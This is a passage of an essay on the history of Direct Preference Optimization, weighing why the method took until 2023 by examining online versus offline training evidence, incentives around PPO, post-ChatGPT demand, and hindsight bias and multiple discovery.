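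Anthropic ran the cleanest of these experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) put new models in front of crowdworkers roughly every week and used the resulting comparisons to train the next ones. To test whether fresh data helped, they trained two 52-billion-parameter models with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came from their early models. The other came in equal parts from those models, from a stage at which a preference model picked the best of several samples, and from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues call their process "online" training but note that this use of the term is unconventional, because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing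 with the same one.

These experiments are good evidence that a reward model needs labels on the kind of text the current policy generates, at least for harder tasks. They don't test an offline policy loss, because the policy learned from its own samples in every arm. Fresh labels would have worked just as well for DPO, and Anthropic's weekly comparisons could have gone straight into its loss.

John Schulman of OpenAI made a different case for reinforcement learning, based on truthfulness, in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, a month before DPO appeared. He argued that a model learns to make things up if it is trained to imitate answers containing facts it does not know. Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers, penalize wrong ones and score an admission of ignorance in between, so the model can learn the limits of its knowledge.

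Schulman was arguing against imitation, and DPO does more than imitate, since it also makes the losing answer less likely relative to the winner. But part of his argument still applies to DPO on a fixed dataset. Whether an answer reflects learned information or is a guess depends on the model that produces it, so comparing another model's answers reveals little about what the model being trained has learned. The remedy is to compare answers from the model being trained, which DPO can use as easily as PPO can.

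The belief may have delayed DPO by stopping researchers from looking for an offline loss, but this is a guess about what they were thinking. When the three teams explain their choices about online data, they do not mention trying or rejecting an offline policy loss. That omission is weak evidence either way, because people seldom write about methods that never occurred to them. Jaques and colleagues' dialogue systems and SLiC-HF-direct are also counterexamples, since both learned from recorded data before DPO appeared.

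### Comparing online and offline training

DPO's release let people test whether training needs fresh samples, and a loud argument soon followed. Lambert collected the exchanges in late 2023 in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, had objected that DPO lacks exploration and is poorly suited to initial training on real data. The developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, had tried DPO and seen no significant improvement over their starting model, so they released a version trained with an online algorithm. But the best open models of that autumn had used DPO. Lambert thought this was partly chance and found most of the evidence inconclusive.

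Xu and colleagues ran a broad comparison a few months later that included an iterative version of DPO. This version samples new responses from the latest model, uses a reward model (or, for code, test cases) to pick winners and losers, trains on the pairs, and repeats.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
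| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness on the safety prompts, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, competition-level programming problems solved | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue and safety rows are for 7-billion-parameter models, and the programming rows are for a 34-billion-parameter model. In direct comparisons of dialogue responses, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% and DPO won 30%, with the rest ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

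Fresh samples thus closed much of the gap in dialogue and all of it in safety, though not in helpfulness. Iterative DPO made the model worse at code, but I am wary of the zero in the table.

Xu and colleagues report that this model had begun to write meaningless snippets, which looks more like a failed training run than a typical result. PPO also did badly with a small batch size and none of their refinements, cutting the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes, of which a larger batch was the most important, raised the share to 44.4%.

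Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller difference in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. Switching from comparisons based on the website StackExchange to UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, raised DPO's average by 4.3 points.

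PPO and DPO differ in much more than the source of their responses, so neither study isolates the effect of sampling. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind isolated it in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by training policies with the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO's, and changing only the source of the response pairs. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabeled four public datasets. The offline policies, mostly with 770 million parameters, trained directly on those labels. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same labels and then judged pairs of responses that the policy had just written.

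At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. The models were small by 2024 standards, and a model judged the comparisons, so there is some doubt about how far the result extends.

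### Why fresh samples help

The result is odd because the online policies had no extra human judgements, since their reward model was trained on the same labels. As Swamy and colleagues point out, passing data through a reward model can only lose information.

One possible explanation is that online training covers more responses. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs and training an offline policy on them. On three of the four datasets, this policy did little better than one trained on the original data, although it had trained on the same pairs as the online policy. Training on the pairs in their original order would be identical to the online run, and light shuffling did no harm. Performance seems to depend on the pairs resembling the policy's current output.

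Better responses did not help much either. An offline policy trained on pairs written by a fully trained online policy ended only slightly above its starting point. Pairs worked better when the starting model wrote at least one of the two responses. Larger policies narrowed the gap, but slowly.

Tang and colleagues also found some evidence of the coverage problem. The offline policies became better at telling winning from losing responses in the dataset, reaching 60% to 70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed just below 50% but still wrote better responses. The winning responses in the dataset became less probable in every run, especially the offline ones, just as A and B both lose probability to C in the toy example. When Tang and colleagues switched to a loss that only imitates the winning response, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. This suggests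 that part of the problem comes from using a loss that lowers the probability of the losing response, as DPO and IPO both do.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that training a reward model first helps because many tasks are easier to check than to do. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognize a good summary, and a reward model can learn that rule from limited data, even if it is as large as the policy. Online training then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, whereas offline training searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both the online and offline runs on the summarization task, so that the choice of algorithm would not affect the comparison. They report evidence against several rival explanations and describe their own as the one with the least evidence against it. Their explanation also fits Tang and colleagues' observation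 that a preference model ranks pairs of responses more accurately than a policy of the same size trained offline.

How much fresh samples help depends on the task. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), including four members of the DPO team (Sharma, Rafailov, Ermon and Finn), tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They designed rewards so that they could control which responses scored best. One reward favoured the shortest possible response, which the starting model rarely wrote. Another favoured responses of about 203 tokens, the average length in the data. They then trained with PPO on samples of varying freshness. Fresher samples gave clearly better results when the goal was short responses, but made almost no difference when the gowas average length. Fresher samples helped most when the comparisons were also skewed away from what the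 starting model wrote.

This may reconcile some of the conflicting results. If a model can already write good chat responses, a fixed dataset can be enough to make them more likely. PPO's lead was largest on competition problems, where the starting model rarely produces correct solutions. This fits the 2026 analysis by Yang and colleagues, who warned about preferred responses that are too improbable under the reference model.

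### How developers use DPO now

Developers have mostly stopped treating the choice as one or the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, lists the need for comparisons between the trained model's own responses as one of two main challenges with preference data, along with the cost and difficulty of collecting it.

Meta's 2024 recipe for Llama 3 shows how DPO can use fresh samples. Meta trained in six rounds and collected new comparisons in each, using its latest models. Each DPO run used a fixed dataset, but Meta updated the dataset between rounds as the model changed. Meta also tried PPO and reported that DPO took less computing power on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. That result conflicts with the comparisons above, and Meta had the means to run PPO properly.

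The Allen Institute for AI combined the methods in Olmo 3, a family of open models released in November 2025. Its reasoning models went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics and code. For the DPO stage, the institute paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a much smaller one and treated the large model's answers as the preferred ones, so none of the answers came from Olmo itself. Starling's developers had imagined much the same sequence in 2023, with offline training to make a strong initial model and online training to improve it.

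Reasoning models have strengthened the case for online methods. Swamy and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both learned from their own samples. When a program can check the answer, developers need no human comparisons, and DPO loses its main advantage.

### Fresh samples and the missing step

The belief was partly right, because online training usually does better than training on a fixed dataset, by a little in chat and sometimes by a lot in code. A researcher at OpenAI in 2020 who thought PPO's samples were worth generating had a defensible view, even if no experiment at the time had tested it against an offline loss.

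This belief is a weak explanation for the delay because it concerns which responses to train on, while the reparameterization concerns which loss to use. The DPO loss can also be used on fresh samples. The policy generates two responses to a prompt, a person or a reward model picks the better one, the loss is used to update the policy, and the process repeats. Swamy and colleagues did this with DPO, Tang and colleagues with IPO, and Xu and colleagues in rounds. Tang and colleagues write that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated dataset "is effectively an online algorithm". OpenAI could have done the same in 2019, dropping the value network and still training on fresh samples.

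The belief may still have delayed DPO by making the discovery look less valuable. If training needed fresh samples and a reward model to judge them, DPO would remove only the value network. Researchers who believed this would have been more likely to look for a better reinforcement learning algorithm than for a way to avoid reinforcement learning. This is plausible for OpenAI, but less so for Anthropic, whose crowdworkers supplied new comparisons every week. A DPO loss could have used those comparisons directly, without a reward model.

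The belief also doesn't explain why DPO arrived in 2023. If it had been holding the method back, something should have weakened it before then. But the belief was still common after DPO appeared in May 2023, as the objections that autumn show, and members of the DPO team later published evidence for it.

The belief explains where the reparameterization appeared a little better than it explains when. A laboratory with its own labelers and a working reward model could always get more fresh data, so it gave up little by insisting on it. A university group that relied on the comparisons OpenAI and Anthropic had released had only a fixed dataset, and so had more reason to ask what it could do with one.

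## Investment in PPO and the late demand for an alternative

Incentives may explain why an alternative to PPO came so late. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for labelers, fresh samples and large PPO runs. The laboratories with the comparison data already had a working PPO system and people who knew how to run it, so they had little to gain from a replacement and did not look for one. Most other researchers could not afford PPO and had the most to gain from an alternative, but they took little interest in RLHF until ChatGPT made it famous.

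This explanation needs evidence of inertia at the few companies that had everything they needed, and separate evidence that demand for an alternative came late among everyone else.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

A sunk cost is money or effort that a group has already spent and cannot recover. A switching cost is what the group would take on by replacing one method with another, including writing new code, retraining staff and risking that the replacement fails. Sunk costs should not influence the decision, but switching costs can be a good reason to keep an older method.

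Suppose a laboratory has spent $5 million on its PPO system and pays $100,000 for each training run. A new method would cost $2 million to install and $60,000 per run. The laboratory can't recover the $5 million either way. Switching saves $40,000 per run, so it is worth the money only if the laboratory plans more than 50 more runs. A manager who plans 200 more runs but keeps PPO to avoid wasting the $5 million is making the sunk-cost mistake.

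The argument from inertia requires that the laboratories had a working PPO system and would have gained little by replacing it. It also requires that researchers do not look for methods they would not adopt, which is less obvious.

OpenAI had expertise in PPO. In an interview with John Schulman, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as the head of OpenAI's post-training team, the leader of the work that created ChatGPT, and an author of the PPO paper. Companies had also built training systems that suited PPO. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, from early 2024, Lambert said that Anthropic and similar companies had designed their systems around a model that has to generate text at many points during training. PPO requires this, but DPO on a fixed dataset does not.

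Switching to DPO might also have required laboratories to reorganize their work. In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that, judging by many conversations, the leading laboratories clearly separate reward-model training from policy training, a separation that DPO makes impossible. Keeping the two separate lets a laboratory improve its reward model without changing the policy, and reuse that model to filter data or choose the best of several responses.

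### Evidence for inertia

These facts make inertia plausible but do not show that it kept anyone from finding DPO. Awesome Papernotes' *DPO*, an anonymous online summary, attributes Stanford's success to OpenAI veterans being "anchored by years of PPO engineering inertia", but gives no evidence.

Louis Castricato, who helped found CarperAI, the group behind the open-source RLHF library trlX, told Interconnects that OpenAI was committed to PPO because it had worked well for robotics and games. He said Anthropic became committed too when several reinforcement learning researchers moved there from OpenAI. In his view PPO worked "not well at all for text", although he agreed with Lambert that it can work very well with enough engineering. But he was describing other people's companies, and said he did not know whether OpenAI still used PPO.

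The claim that investment in PPO kept laboratories from looking for an alternative remains a guess, though people repeat it as fact. No one at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind seems to have said publicly that this happened at their laboratory.

No one seems to have said that a laboratory found the DPO loss first and kept it secret. This is only weak evidence that none did, because companies had commercial reasons to hide a cheaper method. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* in late 2023 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not share even the little they understand about RLHF. But both companies published long accounts of their PPO training in 2022, which would have been odd if they had already replaced it. An earlier, unpublished discovery is therefore possible, though there is no positive evidence for one, and it would mean that the delay was partly in publication.

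Anthropic's early history offers a rough test of whether investment in code kept labs using PPO. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and presumably had to write new training code, so they could have switched methods much more easily than OpenAI could, yet they used PPO again. If inertia played a part, it came more from what people knew and trusted than from the software they had built.

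Meta moved from PPO for Llama 2 in 2023 to DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, which suggests that switching was practical once a published alternative existed.

The difficulty of replacing PPO better explains why a group would not adopt an alternative than why it would not discover one. Deriving the DPO loss and testing it on a small model would not have required OpenAI to replace anything. Researchers at large companies often publish methods that their employers' products do not use. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that people don't look for methods they wouldn't adopt. This may be true of engineers who maintain PPO systems, but it is less plausible for researchers, who also work out of curiosity and to publish.

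The other problem is that investment in PPO might explain why OpenAI did not find DPO first, but not why the many people without that investment also took until 2023. Korbak and colleagues openly doubted that reinforcement learning was the right framework, and the Stanford group behind IQ-Learn already knew how to recover a reward from a policy.

### PPO outside the large laboratories

Before ChatGPT, outsiders who wanted to use RLHF had a hard time. Castricato experimented with PPO for language models in 2021. The open library for this was Leandro von Werra's TRL, which Castricato remembers as abandoned and full of bugs at the time. When he and his colleagues tried RLHF, he told Interconnects, there was "no traction whatsoever". He and Alex Havrilla copied TRL's code to add support for DeepSpeed, which spreads the training of a large model over many processors, and ended up rewriting the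 library as trlX.

Scaling PPO up brought more problems. For models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs. The value network needed training on its own before the policy could start to learn. PPO also alternates between generating text and updating the model, and CarperAI used different software for each task. After every update, the team had to transfer the new weights from the training software to the generating software, and Castricato doesn't think they ever found an efficient way to do this. He estimates that at one stage, about 80% of the processing time was spent on CPU work while the expensive GPUs were idle.

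His advice for making PPO work was to start hundreds of runs and stop the bad ones early, since the first three or four updates usually show whether a run is failing. A team can launch 300 and keep the three most promising. That is reasonable for a company with a large cluster but of little use to a graduate student. Lambert pointed out another difficulty in the same interview. PPO came from control problems in which an agent starts with no skills, and people expected the tricks from that setting to work for fine-tuning a model that already writes well. Slides for a Stanford language-processing course (2026) still describe reinforcement learning with language models as very hard to get right.

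The DPO team also had trouble with PPO. In a guest lecture for CS234, Stanford's reinforcement learning course, Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell traced the method to their difficulty getting PPO to work on particular research problems (*Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024)). The original paper supports this account, which might otherwise be put down to hindsight. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that the challenges of applying reinforcement learning to large problems such as fine-tuning language models had motivated them to look for something simpler.

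OpenAI had run into similar difficulties by 2019, but it had reason to improve PPO because it could hire engineers to make it reliable, whereas a small university group without that option was better off avoiding it. This is the most convincing form of the argument from incentives, and it does not assume that anyone at OpenAI was irrationally attached to old code.

### When outsiders could try RLHF

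If a lack of means had held outsiders back, DPO should have followed soon after the necessary models and data became public.

| Date | What became public | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2-large; OpenAI's PPO code and some of its labels | Small tests of preference training |
| September 2020 | OpenAI's comparisons of summaries | Training on a large set of human preferences |
| 2021 | GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | The same training with a much better model |
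| April 2022 | Anthropic's comparisons of dialogue | Preference training for a general assistant |
| By November 2022 | trlX | PPO on large clusters without writing the code from scratch |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A widely understood reason to want RLHF |
| February to April 2023 | LLaMA, GPT-4 and Pythia | Stronger open models, and an automatic judge of responses |

From 2021 on, more than a year before ChatGPT, an outsider could have trained a fairly capable model on human comparisons, but the demand came later.

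ChatGPT changed the demand abruptly. In the abstract of an MIT talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Eric Mitchell described a "phase shift in public interest, private investment, and research priorities". At CarperAI, interest in the trlX library grew rapidly. The group had designed it for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and their own engineers, but many of the new users were bloggers and hobbyists. Castricato recalled that people asked him for help with a 400-million-parameter model while he was busy with a 40-billion-parameter one. These newcomers had no existing PPO system to give up and could not run 300 experiments at once, so they had the most to gain from a simpler method.

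For several months, groups trying to reproduce RLHF in the open had few good options. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that many were struggling when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that most models advertised as aligned had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

Demand affects whether people adopt a method as well as whether they discover it, as the earlier method implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) illustrates. ILQL trains on recorded text with rewards attached. It learns to predict the total reward that will follow each choice of token, then uses the predictions to adjust the language model's probabilities. CarperAI added ILQL to trlX before ChatGPT, but Castricato thinks hardly anyone else in the open-source community used it. He told Interconnects that if ILQL had come out a week after ChatGPT, people would have built their tools around it instead of DPO, and called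 the difference "just a timing thing". He also conceded that DPO is simpler, and he was not a neutral judge of ILQL because his own library had promoted it.

Someone had therefore invented an offline alternative to PPO before there was mass demand for one. The lack of demand made such work rarer and easier to overlook once published.

Despite demand for an alternative, DPO did not spread immediately. Lambert says it took until about autumn 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked. DPO then spread quickly, partly because it fitted the tools people already had. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) lists extreme simplicity and compatibility with existing training libraries among DPO's main characteristics. In their CS234 lecture, the DPO team said that nine of the top ten open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard had recently used it.

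### The experiments in the DPO paper

The original DPO experiments show more precisely what someone would have needed to demonstrate the method earlier. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on three tasks.

| Task | Model | Source of preferences | Judge | Main result for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2-large | A sentiment classifier | The same classifier | Highest reward at every KL divergence |
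| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J | People, through OpenAI's dataset | GPT-4 | About 61% wins against human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO |
| Single replies in dialogue | Pythia-2.8B | People, through Anthropic's dataset | GPT-4 | About as good as choosing the best of 128 samples |

In the film review experiment, the model received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it positively. Since any method can raise the reward by moving further from the reference model, the team compared rewards at equal KL divergence. They did 22 training runs across all the methods, varying the limit on how far the model could move. β ranged from 0.05 to 5 for DPO, and the target divergence ranged from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 training steps, they measured the average reward and the divergence, then plotted the results.

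DPO did better than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores in place of a learned reward model. Reward model errors could not explain PPO's shortfall with the true scores, so PPO must have been failing to optimize its own objective. Ziegler and colleagues had seen the same kind of shortfall in 2019. The Stanford team had made some effort to give PPO a fair chance by trying both a standard version and one of their own, which used 1,024 samples per update and normalized the rewards.

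For summarization, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J, which CarperAI released. The 61% and 57% figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less. The team had barely tuned β for DPO, so DPO's best possible result may have been higher.

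They also asked volunteers to compare summaries, because a language model's judgement might differ from a person's. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, with DPO at a temperature of 0.25 and PPO at 0. GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when asked to value concision and 47% when it was not, so the method it favoured depended on the wording of the question. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time.

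The DPO team did not train its own PPO model for the dialogue test. It tried a public one from the trlX project, but found no prompt or temperature at which that model outperformed the untuned Pythia-2.8B. DPO was the only computationally efficient method the team tested that improved on the preferred replies in Anthropic's dataset. Given how later, better-tuned versions of PPO performed, this comparison is more informative about the open PPO models of early 2023 than about PPO itself.

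The film-review test could have been run with what was available in 2019, so model size did not prevent an earlier demonstration. A classifier supplied the preferences, so the test did not need paid labelers either.

The other tests depended more on recent work. CarperAI supplied the fine-tuned GPT-J and the public PPO dialogue model, and the team used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 as its judge. Without GPT-4, they would have needed many more human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. A university group could still have run a smaller version of the summary test in 2021 with human judges, as OpenAI had done, but the work would have cost more and the paper would have been less impressive.

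An earlier paper might also have attracted little attention. Few people in 2020 thought that RLHF mattered, so a simpler way to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews would have looked like a minor technical improvement. That could have discouraged someone from pursuing the idea or writing it up, but it would not have stopped anyone from having it.

### Four papers in one spring

The timing of similar work is the best evidence that demand mattered. RRHF appeared in April 2023, SLiC-HF on 17 May, *Inverse Preference Learning* on 24 May and DPO on 29 May. RRHF and SLiC-HF train a language model to rank responses, while *Inverse Preference Learning* removes the reward network from preference learning in robotics. RRHF came from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, SLiC-HF from Google, and the other two from separate teams at Stanford. The DPO paper cites none of the other three, so it probably did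 not build on them.

All four papers appeared within six months of ChatGPT's release. If each had been equally likely to appear in any of the 44 months after September 2019, the chance of all four appearing in the last six would have been about 1 in 2,900. If ten times as many people were working on such problems after ChatGPT as before, the chance rises to about 14%. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, but an increase in researchers could explain the cluster without any new mathematical insight.

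The calculation exaggerates the coincidence, because people looking for work like DPO notice papers published around the same time. ILQL was part of the same search for offline methods and came out earlier. Ranking losses for text are older than any of these papers.

A conference deadline also explains part of the timing. Full papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, were due on 17 May 2023. SLiC-HF came out that day, and the two Stanford papers followed within two weeks. Researchers often post papers online around the time they submit them, so the close dates are weak evidence of anything else. But the deadline recurs every year, and no similar group of papers had appeared around the earlier ones.

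New open models are less likely to be the common cause. RRHF used LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, but SLiC-HF used Google's T5 models, a family dating from 2019, and DPO's first two experiments used GPT-2-large and GPT-J. GPT-4 made evaluation cheaper for the DPO team, but SLiC-HF relied on a ranking model and human judges.

The stated motives fit the demand explanation better. The RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO papers all present their methods as simpler alternatives to PPO. *Inverse Preference Learning* fits less well, because it came from work mainly on robotics, where researchers had their own reasons to avoid a separate reward network. But Hejna and Sadigh also had language models in mind.

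SLiC-HF also counts against the argument from inertia. Google had as much expertise in reinforcement learning as any company and had the resources for large PPO runs, yet some of its researchers looked for an alternative to PPO and found one.

Low demand could explain a long delay without any special obstacle, because even an easy idea can go unnoticed for several years by bad luck when few people are looking. Suppose that each group working seriously on RLHF had a 5% chance per year of finding the DPO loss, and that five such groups were active between September 2019 and ChatGPT's release three years and two months later. The chance that none of them would find it in that time is about 44%. If 50 groups were then active for the next six months, the chance that at least one would find it is about 72%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real numbers and the groups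 were not equally well prepared.

The late-demand explanation is weakest for OpenAI, which knew before ChatGPT that RLHF was useful and whose researchers had named cost as a limitation in 2020. The explanation has to treat OpenAI as one of a small number of groups that could have found DPO and happened not to.

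## Hindsight and what one delayed idea can show

It is hard to accept that OpenAI happened not to find DPO, because the derivation looks so easy. People often call such a result obvious in hindsight, which can mean that it is easy to check, that it is easy to derive once someone has posed the right question, or that the question itself is easy to think of. A long delay is strange only in the last case.

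DPO is easy to check, since anyone comfortable with logarithms can follow the half-page derivation. It is also easy to derive from the right question. If someone at OpenAI had asked in 2019 which loss on the policy would give the same result as fitting a reward model and then optimizing against it perfectly, several people on the team could probably have answered in an afternoon, because the question already involves both of the formulas they would have needed to combine.

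It was harder to think of asking which reward a given policy is best for than to find the answer. People who used the formula in RLHF started from a reward and looked for a policy. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning did ask the question, but mostly about demonstrations.

Readers have disagreed about how obvious the result is. A few weeks after the NeurIPS conference of December 2023, Andrew Ng praised DPO in his letter *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute* as mathematical insight by "an academic group thinking deeply" and said he felt like giving the group a standing ovation. In early 2025, Chijiwa and colleagues proved in two sentences that fine-tuned models and rewards correspond one to one, which is close to the central idea of DPO. They called this correspondence "somewhat obvious." However, they were judging only one step of the method Ng had praised as a whole, and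 they had already read the DPO literature.

### Judging the past with the answer in hand

Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on this problem in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper (Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*). Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff first told some groups how the war had supposedly ended, giving each group a different ending, and told another group no ending. People rated an outcome as more likely if they had heard that it happened, whether or not the report was true. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered.

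In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, or as others who did not know it had answered. They overestimated what they or the others would have known. AHRQ PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) summarizes the result as "creeping determinism", the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been nearly inevitable.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 59%, then lowered this to 49% when asked to judge as if they did not know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that people remembered their expectations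 as closer to what happened than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards.

If hindsight bias is real, people who know the DPO derivation will overestimate how likely a good team was to find it in 2019. They will also read too much into the near misses. Khalifa and colleagues' remark that the ratio of two texts' probabilities does not require the normalizing constant Z looks like a clue now, but in 2020 they made it in passing while working on a sampling problem. The record fits this prediction, since several capable groups had most of the ideas the derivation needed and pursued other work. But hindsight bias can only explain why the delay surprises people, not why it happened.

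The experiments may understate the problem, because Fischhoff gave his participants four outcomes to choose from, whereas nobody in 2019 had a list of possible training methods that included DPO.

Physicists have a similar argument about special relativity. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) takes up an old suggestion that pure logic should have led to the theory long before 1905, and reconstructs the theory from reasoning available in the 18th and 19th centuries. Such a reconstruction can prove that a derivation was possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely anyone was to find it, because the person choosing each step already knows the result.

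### Multiple discovery and unconnected literatures

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most discoveries are "multiples", which several people make independently. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, including 179 with two discoverers each. On this view, once the necessary knowledge and interest exist, somebody will soon find the result, even if others miss it. Merton also thought that many apparently single discoveries are multiples in disguise, because people who are close to a result give up when someone else publishes it.

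If Merton's pattern holds, other groups should have reached the DPO loss in 2023 or been about to. Several related papers did appear that spring, roughly as Merton would expect, but only the DPO paper contained that loss. No other group seems to have said it was a few weeks away from finding it. The inversion fits Merton's pattern better, since economists and control researchers had each arrived at a version of it.

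His theory explains the years before 2023 less well. By September 2019 the necessary formulas were all in one paper, so if knowledge were enough, someone should have combined them fairly soon. The theory can still hold if an idea also needs many interested people, but then late demand explains the delay.

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed a different reason for delay. He noticed that medical papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, reported that patients often had viscous blood and sticky platelets. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, so nobody had proposed fish oil as a treatment until Swanson did. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients with the primary form of the disease. Swanson called such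 connections undiscovered public knowledge, because the pieces were in print but no one had read them together.

Swanson's theory seems to fit the divide between control and language research, and that divide may help explain why a Stanford team that worked in both fields succeeded. But the theory does not fit OpenAI, which had the optimal policy and the loss on comparisons in the same paper and used them for different purposes.

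Researchers have also studied papers that go unnoticed for years, often called "sleeping beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, analysed 22 million papers and found that late recognition is a matter of degree, with no clear line between ordinary papers and extreme cases. Work in another field often draws attention to a neglected paper. If DPO fit this pattern, an old, unread paper would already have contained its loss. No such paper seems to have turned up after more than three years of heavy interest in DPO, and DPO became popular within months. The pattern does fit one ingredient of DPO, OpenAI's unnumbered formula from 2019.

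### How credit for the formula moved

When an idea spreads, many people first learn about the earlier work it builds on through the idea itself, and some start to credit that work to it. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) proposes a way to adapt a language model to each user's preferences. Its appendix states the formula for the optimal policy as a proposition whose title cites the DPO paper. The paper's first paragraph cites Ziegler and colleagues, but only as a general source on RLHF.

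Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) trace the formula further back. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, they call it a known solution and cite 2008 work by Ziebart and colleagues for the type of problem it solves. How long DPO seems to have taken depends on which source one counts from.

| Work | Source it cites in connection with the formula | Apparent wait for DPO |
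|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Peters and Schaal, 2007, among others | 16 years |
| Lu and colleagues, 2024 | Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | 15 years |
| Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025 | Ziebart, 2010, and Korbak and colleagues, 2022 | 13 years or 1 year |
| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | none |

A historian who relied on the last row would conclude that the formula and the method arrived together, with no delay to explain. Yu and colleagues may have meant only to point readers to a convenient statement of the result, which they also prove themselves. But a reader who stops at that citation will get the wrong date for the formula.

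Merton called this kind of misattribution the palimpsestic syndrome, after manuscripts in which later text covers earlier text. For example, LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, who wrote a different paper the year the experiment was published.

A retelling can hide a delay without giving anyone false credit. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) describes how Einstein told the story of special relativity. His 1905 paper had no references, and his popular book left out Henri Poincaré, who had worked on both the relativity principle and the mathematics. His article for *The Times* used Hendrik Lorentz's name mostly as a label for an equation. Readers got a series of ideas in which each seemed to require the next. A tutorial on DPO has the same effect when it goes from the optimum to the inversion to the loss in three lines, with no sign that years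 passed between them.

### What one case leaves open

People ask about DPO's delay because DPO succeeded. They rarely ask why an equally short derivation took four years if its result was useless, or notice the derivations that took a week. Without those cases for comparison, it is hard to say whether DPO's delay of three years and eight months is unusual.

Failed attempts are also missing from the record. Someone may have derived the loss in 2020, tried it on a small model with a poor value of β and moved on. Early versions of an idea can also take a form that few people would notice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the AI Scientist, an automated research system, produced a rough study in 2024, months before DeMoss and colleagues published effectively the same idea in more depth. A history based on well-known papers would probably begin with the later paper.

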